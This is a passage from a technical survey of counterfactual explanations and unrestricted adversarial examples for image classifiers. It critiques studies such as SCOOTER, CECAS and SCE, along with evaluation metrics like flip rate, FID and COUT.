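The freight car result, which Bender, Kunz and colleagues describe as removing a fifth of the remaining error, is weaker than it looks because the test set had only 28 freight cars with tracks. Classifying one more of them correctly would raise the average accuracy over the four groups by 0.9 percentage points, slightly more than the whole improvement. The first author also decided which directions counted as shortcuts in the two ImageNet tasks. The fireboat result is more convincing. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on pictures without a water jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on pictures with one. We would expect this difference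 if the planted shortcut had caused the errors.

For a blond-hair classifier built directly on CLIP, retraining on counterfactuals removed 71% of the remaining error, while deleting the direction for gender from the features removed 23%. Foundation models seem to encode the same concept along several directions, so deleting one leaves the others in place, while changing the image affects all of them at once.

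DiDAE also reduces the teacher's work, because one decision about a direction can cover every picture made with it. With 10 directions, three classifiers and 100 pictures for each combination, the teacher makes 10 decisions instead of 3,000. Judging directions instead of individual pictures made no real difference to the repair on the square task. On blond hair, it reduced the share of error removed from 33% to 21%, probably because the directions there are less cleanly separated.

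### Counterfactual training

CFKD repairs a classifier that has already learned a shortcut. Altmeyer and Buszydlik use counterfactuals while the classifier is still learning. Their program takes some of the training examples, follows the gradient from each one towards another class, and saves two points from the same path:

- The last point at which every feature has changed by less than ε becomes an adversarial example, with its original label.
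- The point at which the classifier becomes confident enough of the target class becomes a counterfactual.

Suppose each step changes the most altered pixel by 0.02, ε is 0.1, and the classifier reaches the required confidence after 30 steps. The picture after step 4 is the adversarial example, and the one after step 30 is the counterfactual. Finding the adversarial example takes almost no extra computation, because the search for the counterfactual passes through it.

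The classifier learns to give the adversarial example its original label. For the counterfactual x', the program also picks a real example x⁺ of the target class and minimises

E(x⁺) − E(x')

where E is minus the classifier's score for the target class. This raises the score of the real example and lowers that of the counterfactual. If the search turned a 3 into a poor 7, the classifier learns to score it lower than a real 7, so later searches have to draw better ones. Once the counterfactuals resemble real 7s, the two effects roughly cancel. A further penalty stops the scores from becoming too large.

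Altmeyer and Buszydlik define an adversarial example by the size of the change, and acknowledge that this differs from Freiesleben's requirement of a mistake. They follow Szegedy and colleagues, who described adversarial changes as imperceptible. The definition is convenient for training because a program can measure the size of a change, while a new label would have to come from a person. But the classifier may still be right at step 4, so some of these adversarial examples don't fool it. Training on them is still useful because it helps keep the classifier's answer stable around real data.

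By the same definition, a cow on sand isn't an adversarial example even if the classifier labels it "camel", because too many pixels have changed. The program treats it as a counterfactual without checking whether the animal changed. Training may still weaken the shortcut, since the program compares the picture with real camels and lowers the picture's score for "camel".

They tested the method on four synthetic datasets, four tables of real data, and MNIST, comparing the results with those from ordinarily trained networks. The average distance between counterfactuals and real examples of the target class fell by 59% on synthetic data arranged in circles, by about 10% on three of the four real tables, and by 6% on MNIST. A second measure, which compares whole distributions, improved by 94% on the circles. On MNIST it got 70% worse, but the standard error was 218 percentage points, too large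 to draw any conclusion. The evidence that counterfactual images become more realistic is therefore thin, though the printed digits look more recognisable.

The gains in robustness were larger. Under gradient attacks that could change each feature by up to 0.1, the ordinary networks' accuracy sometimes fell almost to zero, while the new networks' accuracy fell much less. Accuracy on unaltered data stayed about the same, except on one credit dataset, where it fell substantially. Training on the adversarial examples alone, or with the counterfactual term alone, also improved robustness, but using both gave the most consistent results. The comparison was with undefended networks, so it doesn't show that the method beats the best adversarial training.

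Counterfactuals also became harder to find. On the Adult income data, the share of searches that changed the classifier's answer fell from 99% to 68%. Altmeyer and Buszydlik don't regard this as a fault, since the training is meant to remove easy, implausible ways to change the answer.

When a user protects a feature such as age, the search leaves it unchanged and the training doesn't penalise counterfactuals for an implausible age, so the classifier tends to rely more on other features. Protecting age reduced the classifier's median sensitivity to it from 0.20 to zero on data about credit card defaults, but on another credit dataset sensitivity rose from 0.16 to 0.71. Other features can also act as proxies for the protected one.

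### Keeping shortcuts out of the explanation

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately protect features only while searching for a counterfactual. This changes the explanation but not the classifier, whereas protecting a feature during training can change what the classifier relies on.

Their program, CECAS, attacks the classifier through a denoiser, as ACE does. It also divides the classifier's internal features into causal factors, which determine the class, and spurious ones. A small extra network learns to predict the class from the spurious factors, and the search then minimises

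L(f(F(x')), target) + α · Lₛ

where F is the same filter as in ACE, Lₛ measures how much the small network's prediction has changed, and α sets the strength of the constraint.

Qiao and colleagues argue that changing spurious factors makes the pictures less realistic and rarely gives people an explanation they can act on. When ACE made young women look old, it sometimes put dark patches on their chins. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between beards and age among the men in the data. Their own method avoids the patches.

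But if the patch raised the classifier's score for "old", it was very informative, because it showed that the classifier treats something like a beard as a sign of age even on a woman's face. If the patch didn't affect the score, removing it improved the explanation. Restoring the original chin and running the classifier again would show whether it did.

Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may rely on spurious factors, and their results suggest that it does. The flip rate for a smile classifier fell steadily as they increased α. They conclude that many of the flips at low α came from shortcuts, and that a higher α gives counterfactuals more faithful to "causal semantics". These counterfactuals may represent smiling more accurately, but an explanation of a classifier should reflect what the classifier relies on, including any shortcuts.

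The square task is an extreme case. Before its repair, that classifier scored 51% on balanced pictures, so it must have relied almost entirely on the background. An unconstrained search would change the background and expose the problem. A search that kept the background fixed should usually fail, and reporting that failure would also be informative. With a weaker constraint, the search might combine a faint change to the background with an obvious change to the square, and the user would then think the classifier was working properly.

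The method must also separate spurious factors from causal ones. In their traffic example, Qiao and colleagues call a sign's shape spurious and its content causal, but drivers recognise a stop sign partly by its octagonal shape. The program makes this division automatically, on the assumptions that the spurious factors are independent of the causal ones and that the causal ones determine the class. If both were true, the spurious factors would contain no information about the class, and the small network could predict the class no better than chance. The penalty can therefore work as intended only if the assumption of independence is false.

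CECAS still had higher flip rates than ACE in most of the tests. For gender in high-resolution CelebA faces, the rates were 99.95% for CECAS and 26.75% for ACE. A plausible reason is that CECAS has no distance penalty in its main search and uses one only to decide which parts of the picture to redraw. The constraint is unlikely to be the reason, since strengthening it lowers the flip rate.

The constraint is useful to someone who wants to know what would really change the class, but it can hide shortcuts from someone checking a classifier for them. Scores that penalise images for showing a shortcut can do the same. Running the search both with and without the constraint would serve both people. If the classifier's prediction changed for 95% of images in an unconstrained search but only 40% with the background fixed, an engineer would have good reason to suspect that the classifier relies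 on the background.

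## Asking people whether an attack image is valid

An unrestricted attack can change a picture by any amount, so people have to check what the result shows. The contest that Brown and colleagues proposed in 2018 therefore relied on human judges. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* explains that human judging made it possible to accept any picture from an attacker, not just slightly altered test images.

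### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Defenders would submit classifiers that answered "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would have full access to each classifier. A single picture would defeat a classifier if people clearly saw one class and the classifier gave the other. A classifier could abstain on any attack picture, but on no more than 20% of a private set of ordinary photographs. The first classifier to go undefeated for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

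At least three paid workers would judge each picture, saying whether it contained a bird and, separately, whether it contained a bicycle. Toys and drawings counted. The most confident positive answer was "definitely yes", followed by "I am confident that no other tasker will guess 'no'", so workers had to predict other people's answers as well as give their own.

A picture was valid only if every worker answered "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The bird or bicycle also had to be real, be completely visible and fill at least half of the picture. Photorealistic renderings were acceptable, so an attacker could use a generator.

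Asking about both classes excludes pictures that have two correct labels. If a picture shows a bird perched on a bicycle, a worker who can give only one label might choose "bird", and a classifier that outputs "bicycle" would seem wrong. NatADiff sometimes generated both the true object and the wrong one, so it could produce many such pictures.

The rules favoured the defenders. A picture of a half-hidden bicycle that everyone recognises wouldn't count as a valid attack, although a driverless car has to recognise half-hidden bicycles. Defenders could also appeal to a review board, which could ask more workers or overrule the first ones. Before paying the main prize, the board would check every picture that the workers had rejected.

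Brown and colleagues began with a warm-up in which classifiers faced three fixed attacks. According to a copy of the project page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Chongli Qin and colleagues said by April 2020 that they had solved the warm-up, and the organisers were checking the claim and preparing to launch the main contest. But the contest's repository hasn't changed since September 2020, and its front page still lists the warm-up as under way. The main contest apparently never opened, so nobody found out how well the judging rules would work against determined attackers.

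### The SCOOTER rating task

*SCOOTER* collected over 34,000 ratings from 346 participants, who judged about 3,000 real ImageNet photographs and 7,000 adversarial versions of them. Three of the attacks that produced the adversarial images change colours, and the other three use diffusion models. All six targeted a ResNet-50 network trained to resist changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, so faint noise was unlikely to fool it.

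Each participant, recruited through a crowd-work site, went through three stages:

1. They read the digits in five colour-vision tests. One mistake ended the study.
2. They read about common ways of editing photographs, then picked out the edited image in six pairs. They needed at least five correct answers.
3. They rated 106 images, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty were real photographs, 50 came from a single attack, and six checked whether the participant was paying attention.

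Under the instructions, a greyscale photograph, a social media filter or unusually sharp edges counted as modifications. The instructions also included a warning that real indoor photographs can look yellowish. The advertisement read "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and participants could join a leaderboard. Participants were probably more suspicious than a driver glancing at a road sign, so the results show what careful viewers notice.

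### Testing for the absence of a difference

Most experiments test whether two groups differ. If the test finds no significant difference, the groups may be alike, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. SCOOTER therefore uses an equivalence test, which requires evidence that any difference is small.

They subtracted the average rating of the attacked images from that of the real ones. They then used one statistical test to rule out a true gap below −0.2 and another to rule out a true gap above 0.2, and counted an attack as imperceptible only if both tests gave a p-value below 0.05. The calculation also allowed for differences between participants and between images.

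Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) described a prototype of SCOOTER in *How Real Is Real?*. They said that they couldn't calculate a sample size in advance because nobody knew how large a gap to expect, and they planned to recruit 690 people per attack. The eventual study used 74 people for the first attack and 61 for each of the next two. The researchers then drew 50 million random groups of 50 from each set of participants. The groups' average ratings had standard deviations of only 0.02 to 0.04, so the researchers used 50 people for each later attack. They based the margin of 0.2 on how much the average rating for real photographs varied between groups. The widest range was 0.75 to 1.11.

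This measures how precise the averages are, but it isn't a power calculation, which would give the chance of confirming that a truly imperceptible attack is imperceptible. It also overstates the precision, because any two groups of 50 drawn from the same 61 people share most of their members. Correcting for this overlap raises the standard deviations to about 0.05 to 0.07.

We can make a rough power calculation from the published figures. Ratings of real photographs had a standard deviation of about 1.3. If an attack's images were truly indistinguishable from real ones, 2,500 ratings of each kind would give the gap a standard error of about

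1.3 × √(2/2500) ≈ 0.037

The margin is more than five times the standard error, so the test would nearly always confirm that the attack was imperceptible. Repeated ratings of the same images would make the standard error somewhat larger, but 50 people still seem enough.

The margin is harder to justify, because it reflects random variation between groups of participants rather than the smallest difference that matters to an attacker. Ratings also depend on what else participants see. Real photographs from the same collection averaged 1.03 in one experiment and 0.59 in another. It is therefore safer to compare attacks by the gap between their ratings and those of real photographs than by their raw scores.

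### Results for each attack

The second column of the table shows how often an attack changed the classifier's answer. The ratings cover only the images for which the attack succeeded.

| Attack and method | Answer changed | Attacked images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv: shifts all the colours | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv: recolours selected regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
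| Natural Color Fool: recolours objects using colours from real scenes | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack: alters a diffusion model's code for the image | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP: redraws the image while staying near its original content | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA: searches a diffusion model's codes | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

None of the six attacks came close to passing the equivalence test. Even AdvPP, which mostly sharpened edges and distorted backgrounds, had a gap more than five times the margin. *SCOOTER* presents these failures as significant evidence that people can see a difference, but failing an equivalence test doesn't prove that. The conclusion is still right because the p-values for ruling out a gap above 0.2 were almost exactly 1, so a test in the opposite direction would have shown that the gaps were larger.

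The researchers conclude that an attack's success against the classifier doesn't correlate with how imperceptible it is, but their figures seem to show a trade-off. Of the original six attacks, Natural Color Fool succeeded most often and was the easiest to notice, while AdvPP succeeded least often and was the hardest to notice. A seventh attack, added later, changed the classifier's answer for only 3.6% of images and had the smallest gap, 1.01. Seven attacks on one robust network can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that an attacker has to make visible changes to fool this network often.

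Studying each attack cost about £215, so the researchers also tried OpenAI's GPT-4o as a first screen. They gave it similar instructions and one image at a time. It correctly gave positive ratings to 96% of the real photographs. It gave negative ratings to between 89% and 95% of the images from DiffAttack and the three colour attacks, 61% of those from ACA, and only 29% of those from AdvPP. Rating 2,966 images would have cost about $4.90.

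A low rating from GPT-4o was therefore a good reason to reject an attack, but a high one didn't show that the attack would fool people. OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-4o came out in 2024, so these figures may not hold for a current one. Automatic image-quality scores were even less useful. When the researchers combined eight of them, Natural Color Fool came first.

### Three different questions

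An image may look unmodified, look realistic or still show its source class, but none of these properties guarantees the others. Suppose an attacker starts from a photograph of a lizard.

| Result | Looks unmodified | Looks realistic | Still shows a lizard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same photograph in greyscale | No | Yes | Yes |
| The lizard with bright red patches | No | No | Yes |
| A convincing generated photograph of a salamander | Yes | Yes | No |

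SCOOTER measures whether an image looks unmodified. Realism affects the ratings, since a badly drawn animal won't look like a real photograph. But a greyscale photograph should get a low rating however realistic it is. Nobody asked the participants what an image showed, so the salamander could get a perfect score.

Under *SCOOTER*'s definition, an altered image is an unrestricted adversarial example only if people give it the same label as the original, the classifier gives it a different label, and its ratings fall within the margin. The experiments checked the classifier's label and the ratings, but assumed that the human label hadn't changed.

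That assumption is least safe for ACA. The researchers say its images only "vaguely resemble" the originals and usually show the main object abstractly. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 99% of the original photographs correctly, but only 27% of ACA's images. Of the ACA images that people rated, 53% also fooled all four other classifiers tested. ACA may be a strong attack that transfers well, but classifiers would also disagree with the original label if the object had disappeared, and we would need human labels to tell which explanation is right.

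One way to measure realism is to ask people whether an image could be an ordinary photograph, telling them to ignore filters and greyscale. They should also judge images that the same generator made without an attack, because otherwise researchers might blame the attack for flaws the generator produces anyway.

To check the source class, people must label the image without seeing the original or either of the disputed labels. Song and colleagues' crowd workers did this for digits, but people can't choose sensibly from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It would be easier to adapt the two questions from the bird-or-bicycle contest and ask separately whether the image shows the source class and whether it shows the class the classifier chose. The test should also include unaltered photographs, to show how often people disagree with the official labels even without an attack.

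The human label matters for every attack, because without it we can't say that the classifier was wrong. Whether the attack image also has to look realistic or unmodified depends on the attacker.

### Small changes that alter the human label

People still need to check attack images even when pixel changes are strictly limited. Besides changing a few pixels a lot, Tramèr and colleagues tried changing many MNIST pixels by a limited amount. With a limit of 0.3, their program changed the label people gave to 21% of digits. With a limit of 0.4, it changed 37%, and a researcher editing by hand changed 88%. All the evaluators agreed on the labels of 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

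On the 100 digits that the program had altered by up to 0.4 per pixel, the certified classifier described earlier matched the original labels 96% of the time, but it matched the labels people gave the altered images only 63% of the time. Researchers who kept the original labels would have counted many of its mistakes as successes.

Tramèr and colleagues use a small artificial task to explain how a classifier can ignore changes that matter and still do well on ordinary tests. The true class is +1 or −1. Feature 1 is half that number, so its sign defines the class. Feature 2 is also +1 or −1, but in general it matches the class only about 50.5% of the time. People who build datasets tend to remove unusual examples, so feature 2 might match the class 95% of the time in the cleaned data.

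A classifier that uses only feature 2 gets 95% of the cleaned data right, and its answer doesn't change when an attacker changes every feature by up to 0.99. But changing feature 1 by slightly more than 0.5 changes the true class, and the classifier still gives the same answer. Training a classifier to resist changes larger than 0.5 therefore encourages it to use feature 2, a shortcut, instead of feature 1, which defines the class.

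MNIST may contain similar shortcuts. The number of bright pixels shouldn't be a good guide to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts this fairly well, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel. Training on shifted and rotated digits brought the classifiers' answers closer to people's labels, but the classifiers trained to resist large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

No comparable rates exist for photographs, but Tramèr and colleagues give some examples. In one, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change no larger in straight-line distance than a noise pattern people can't see. They also cite work by Co and colleagues, in which changes of 16/255 per pixel made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. Both "cat" and "shower curtain" are valid ImageNet labels, so a classifier that switched to the second might not be wrong.

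### Success rates without a human label

Suppose an attack changes the classifier's answer for a share S of the images, and people still see the source class in a share q of those. The attack then fools the classifier without changing the class people see in a share S × q of all the images. If nobody checks which class people see, S is only an upper limit on that share.

For ACA, S is 42.8%. If people still saw the source class in 90% of the successful images, the success rate counting only those images would be 38.5%. If they saw it in half, the rate would be 21.4%. Ranking attacks by S alone can also give the wrong order. An attack with S = 90% and q = 50% fools the classifier with an image that people still assign to the source class 45% of the time, while one with S = 60% and q = 95% does so 57% of the time.

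The check has to use images that changed the classifier's answer, since these may have lost their source class much more often than the rest. Five people could each label 100 of these images, chosen at random. That is only 500 judgements, a tenth of the ratings that SCOOTER collected for DiffAttack. If 80 of the images kept their source class, q would probably lie between about 71% and 87%. A second classifier would be cheaper than human raters, but it might make the same mistakes as the first.

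## Scoring counterfactual images

Researchers who develop methods for generating counterfactual images usually compare them using automatic scores and rarely ask people what the images show. Most of these scores depend on the classifier being explained or on similarity to the original photograph. An ordinary adversarial example does well on many of them because it fools the classifier and hardly differs from the photograph.

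### What the usual scores measure

The flip rate is the share of images that the classifier assigns to the target class. *CounterFlow* (2026) has a flip rate of 99.6% on MNIST. An image of a 3 covered in faint static counts as much as a convincing 7 if the classifier labels both as 7.

Pixel distance adds up the changes between the original and the counterfactual, and lower is better, so the static easily gets the better score. Perceptual scores compare the features that another network computes for the two images. One such score, S³, which Jeanneret and colleagues introduced with ACE, is 1 when the two sets of features point in the same direction. For smiles on high-resolution faces, random pairs of photographs scored 0.434 and ACE's finished counterfactuals scored 0.988. ACE's images before the redrawing stage scored higher, at 0.993, although they can contain visible artefacts.

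FID measures realism for a whole set of images. A network called Inception-v3 computes features for the counterfactuals and for real images. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together, then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2√(Σ₁Σ₂))

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Researchers often use the originals as the real images. A method that returned every photograph unchanged would then have a perfect FID of 0, and faint static usually adds little.

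The split FID of Jeanneret and colleagues instead compares counterfactuals made from one part of the data with photographs from the other. This can change how methods rank. For age on high-resolution faces, one version of ACE had a better FID than DiME, an earlier diffusion method (16.4 against 18.7), but a slightly worse split FID (28.2 against 27.8). Splitting removes the reward for copying a particular photograph, but a photograph with faint static can still score well because it resembles other photographs. *CounterFlow* also reports FID against real images of the target class, a stricter test because a 3 with static added doesn't look much like a 7.

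COUT, short for counterfactual transition, measures how quickly the classifier's prediction changes as one copies the altered pixels into the original image, starting with those that changed most. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) defines it as the target class's average probability over the copying steps minus the source class's. It ranges from −1 to 1.

COUT can give an adversarial example a better score for changing the image more than necessary. In the earlier example of the linear classifier for 3s and 7s, a 3 crossed the boundary once every pixel had moved by slightly more than 0.1. Suppose the classifier's probabilities are always close to 0 or 1. If an attacker moves every pixel by 0.25, copying about 40% of the changes into the original image is enough to cross the boundary. The target's probability is then near 0 for the first 40% of the copying and near 1 for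 the rest, so COUT is about 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the attacker moves every pixel by only just over 0.1, the classification changes at the very end of the copying and COUT is close to −1.

This also explains how a method can have a high flip rate and a negative COUT. One version of ACE changed the classifier's answer for 81% of images in the zebra and sorrel horse test, but its COUT was −0.25. The classifier presumably kept its first answer until most of the changes were in place.

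ACE gets a better COUT than FastDiME, a faster version of DiME, probably because it changes fewer pixels. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), which introduced FastDiME, instead attributes the difference to ACE only needing to cross the decision boundary, while FastDiME keeps raising the target's probability. But a higher probability should improve COUT.

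The oracle score is the share of successful counterfactuals that an oracle classifier, standing in for people, also assigns to the target class.

| Score | Would a photograph with faint adversarial static do well? |
|---|---|
| Flip rate | Yes |
| Pixel distance | Yes |
| Perceptual similarity | Usually |
| FID against the originals | Usually |
| Split FID | Usually |
| FID against the target class | Probably not |
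| COUT | Yes, if the attack goes well past the boundary |
| Oracle score | Only if the static also fools the oracle |

Reporting several scores together helps because a higher flip rate alone can look like an improvement even when the images get worse. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) plots flip rate against split FID as the strength of the edit increases. As the baseline method's flip rate approached 100%, its split FID rose above 24, and some of the smiles it generated had glowing teeth.

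Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same method and dataset. For age on high-resolution faces, Jeanneret and colleagues report a COUT of 0.40 or 0.53 for ACE, depending on the distance term, and a flip rate of at least 95% for all their methods. Qiao and colleagues report 0.06 and 63%, and a negative COUT for DiME, which had scored 0.56 in the earlier paper. The two groups may have used different classifiers or settings, but the gap is larger than most of the improvements that such papers report.

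### Testing the scores

Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, checked whether the scores could tell tiny adversarial changes from real changes of class. They made counterfactuals with three methods:

- Wachter and colleagues' gradient search, applied to pixels, which makes small changes that look like an attack.
- Van Looveren and Klaise's search, which uses an autoencoder to steer towards typical images of the target class.
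- Their own generative method, which uses one reversible network both to classify images and to draw them, and makes larger, more realistic changes.

The table shows their results for MNIST digits and for face images in which the methods added or removed make-up. Distance is the sum of the ℓ1 and ℓ2 distances, and lower is better for distance and FID. All the scores cover only images that changed the classifier's answer.

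| Images | Method | Distance | FID | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Gradient search | 16 | 50 | 73% |
| Digits | Search with an autoencoder | 43 | 308 | 38% |
| Digits | Generative method | 99 | 91 | 93% |
| Faces | Gradient search | 147 | 206 | 83% |
| Faces | Search with an autoencoder | 344 | 484 | 33% |
| Faces | Generative method | 684 | 98 | 90% |

The gradient search scored better on distance for both datasets. It also scored better on FID for digits, although the researchers thought its digit images were hard to recognise as the target class. The generative method scored better on FID for faces. The researchers computed FID with a small network of their own instead of Inception-v3. The oracle score was the only metric on which the generative method did better for both datasets.

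They also tested two scores, IM1 and IM2, that measure how well autoencoders reconstruct a counterfactual. An almost completely black picture got a better IM2 score than a legible 8, probably because a black picture is easy to reconstruct. On faces, all three methods had IM1 scores between 0.98 and 1.03, and the gradient search had the best.

This is good evidence that bad images can do well on several of the scores, but weaker evidence that good images do well on the oracle score. Hvilshøj and colleagues judged which images were good by eye, and nobody else labelled them. The comparison also doesn't show which method is best, because the generative method explained a different classifier from the one used with the other two methods. They say they weren't trying to find the best method.

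### Two faults of oracle classifiers

An attack may also fool the oracle. The gradient search's faces got an oracle score of 83%, although the researchers describe its changes as tiny and adversarial. With only two classes, an oracle unaffected by the changes would normally have kept its original answer, and so disagreed with the classifier. Either the faces really changed class, or the attack transferred to the oracle. Transfer is plausible because the oracle had the same design as the explained classifier and differed only in its random initialization. Hvilshøj and colleagues warn that such transfer can happen.

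Another of their experiments suggests how much the choice of oracle matters. They rescaled the pixel values of the same MNIST counterfactuals and trained new oracles to match. The gradient search's score fell from 73% to 48%, while the other two methods' scores changed by about one percentage point. The scores therefore differed most for the images that looked most like attacks. The ranking of the three methods stayed the same, both in this experiment and across ten oracles with different random starts.

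An oracle can also give a low score to an image that correctly exposes a shortcut. If a counterfactual puts a cow on sand and the cow-and-camel classifier switches to "camel", an oracle trained on cows and camels in all kinds of places will still output "cow", which lowers the score. An oracle trained on the same photographs as the classifier may share the shortcut and output "camel", so the image counts as a real change of class.

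FakeMNIST, an artificial dataset that Hvilshøj and colleagues used, is a clear example. Each picture contains a digit, but its label depends only on marks in the top left corner. The generative method changed the marks and left the digits alone. An oracle trained on these labels agreed with the classifier on 99.98% of the method's counterfactuals, but one trained to classify the digits would have detected no change.

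A score that counts changed attributes, such as hair or make-up, has a similar problem. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* warns that it can penalize the explanation method for correlations that the classifier learned. Hvilshøj and colleagues propose a more useful version, the label variation score, which uses an oracle trained separately for each attribute and measures how much each oracle's prediction changes. If a smile classifier's counterfactuals also change the lipstick prediction, the score records the change, and a person decides whether the method is at fault or the classifier learned to link lipstick with smiling.

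In the user study for *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023), a counterfactual counted as a success if people said it still showed the original class. For a classifier of cats and dogs, an altered cat still had to look like a cat. The oracle score would count the same picture as a failure.

### Fidelity, understandability and sufficiency

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that explanation research has paid too much attention to image quality and small changes. They prefer a poor picture that reveals what the classifier uses to a beautiful one that doesn't. They take three requirements from a 1993 paper by Swartout and Moore on expert systems, an early kind of AI program:

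- Fidelity means that the explanation describes what the model really does. The change must be plausible, and the classifier must respond to it strongly.
- Understandability means that only a few meaningful features change. If a face is nearly smiling already, it is better to change the mouth clearly than to make faint changes everywhere, even if the faint changes are smaller in total.
- Sufficiency means that the explanation gives enough information to act on, which may take several different counterfactuals for one photograph.

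DVCE's counterfactuals can look good without faithfully explaining the ordinary classifier, because the method also mixes in a robust classifier's gradient. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* measured the angle between the two classifiers' gradients while making counterfactuals for 100 images and found that it was above 60° about 98% of the time. In the paper's examples, leaving out the ordinary classifier made little difference to the images.

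Bender and colleagues criticize ACE, DiME, FastDiME and the method of Dombrowski and colleagues for a different reason. A classifier's score can have small, accidental dips even among realistic images, and a search that stops at the first dip returns an adversarial example. None of the four methods has a way to avoid this.

Their own method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), first trains a copy of the classifier to give the same answers on altered, blended and adversarial images. The copy's score should vary more smoothly, so its gradient should follow broad trends instead of small dips. For each photograph, SCE then repeats these steps:

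1. Run the image through a diffusion model's denoiser and follow the copy's gradient towards the target class.
2. Block changes that an earlier counterfactual for the same photograph has already used.
3. Restore the original pixels wherever the image has changed little.
4. Stop if the original classifier is confident enough of the new class.

If the first counterfactual removed a person's bow tie, the second has to keep the bow tie and change something else, such as the hat. ACE restores the unchanged areas only once, at the end, while SCE restores them at every step.

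The smoothing affects the direction of the search but not the stopping rule, so SCE will also stop if the path happens to pass through a dip in the original classifier's score. The smoothed copy may also have lost faint patterns that the original relies on, which is the same problem as explaining a robust classifier instead of the one in use.

### How SCE scored

To check fidelity, Bender and colleagues trained yet another copy of the classifier, from a different random start, and ran it on the successful counterfactuals. Their non-adversarial rate is the share of these that also changed the copy's answer. In each cell below, the first figure is the flip rate. The second is the flip rate multiplied by the non-adversarial rate, which gives the share of all attempts that changed both classifiers' answers.

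| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 99% / 97% | 100% / 91% | 100% / 78% | 81% / 75% |
| Blond hair | 51% / 41% | 92% / 59% | 75% / 39% | 91% / 89% |
| Smile, with a copyright tag as a shortcut | 34% / 19% | 89% / 11% | 58% / 9% | 94% / 94% |
| Brightness of a square | 3% / 3% | 32% / 9% | 24% / 9% | 100% / 96% |
| Tumour tissue | 57% / 16% | 93% / 41% | 78% / 47% | 53% / 53% |

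SCE did best on every task except ordinary smiles, where it came last. The table also shows that a high flip rate can be misleading. With the copyright tag, DiME changed the classifier's answer for 89% of faces, but only about one in eight of those images also changed the copy's answer.

Because the second network is a copy of the classifier, it should have learned the same shortcuts. A picture that exposes a shortcut can therefore still pass, which avoids the second fault of ordinary oracles. But the classifier can be wrong about an image that counts as "non-adversarial". For example, a cow on sand passes the test if both networks classify it as a camel. The test may also favour SCE, because SCE follows the gradient of one copy and is then scored by another.

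The evidence for the claim about dips looks more direct in the table than it is. Many of the rival methods' images failed to change the second network's prediction, but this may be because the denoiser let some ordinary adversarial noise through. When Bender and colleagues removed the smoothing from SCE on the square task, the flip rate fell from 100% to 2%. This drop shows that the search got stuck without smoothing, but it doesn't show that the search found realistic adversarial images.

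They also measured how much retraining on the counterfactuals reduced errors in classifiers with known shortcuts. SCE removed 70% of the errors on the smile task with the tag, compared with 38% for ACE, and 93% on the square task, where no other method removed more than 9%. On tumour tissue it removed 22%, compared with 16% for FastDiME, the next best method. Without forcing the counterfactuals to differ, SCE still removed 90% of the errors on the square task.

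Checking whether counterfactual images can help repair a classifier is a better test than scoring image quality, because an image must contain useful information to help with the repair. Bender and colleagues describe this test as a simulated human study in which an oracle replaces the user. Unlike the oracle, though, a person may not always recognise whether the right feature has changed.

### Do counterfactuals help people understand a classifier?

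The most careful of these studies, *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), suggests that counterfactual images help only a little. The researchers invented two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. They also made colour and block shape partly predict the animal in the training data. Because they could change one attribute at a time, they knew what their classifier relied on. Changing the legs altered its prediction 41.7% of the time, compared with 7.1% for colour, 3.9% for block shape and 2.6% for the background.

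In the main study, 240 people judged which attributes mattered to the classifier. Each person saw one kind of explanation: counterfactuals, groups of images illustrating concepts inside the network, or a grid of 50 ordinary images sorted by the classifier's output. People who saw counterfactuals identified some attributes more accurately than those who saw the grid, but did about as well overall. People who saw the concept explanations did worse than those who saw the grid.

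The grid is a demanding but fair comparison, since anyone who can run a classifier can make one. The study tested only one counterfactual method, on artificial images, so newer diffusion methods may do better. In their pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues noticed that people would approve a model for use even when they knew it was biased, so asking people whether they trust a classifier is a poor way to find out what they have learned about it.

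Other studies have asked people to predict a model's behaviour. *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (2021) used a model that answers questions about pictures, such as "What is the woman holding?" People who saw counterfactual images were better at predicting when its answer would change than people who saw none. This is encouraging, but showing no examples is a weaker baseline than showing a sorted grid.

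Earlier results were less positive. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reviews a study with only 26 participants and a more conclusive one that used doodles. The doodle study found no benefit from counterfactual examples and attributed this to people finding them surprising. The paper adds that seeing drawings from up to three other classes at once may have confused people.

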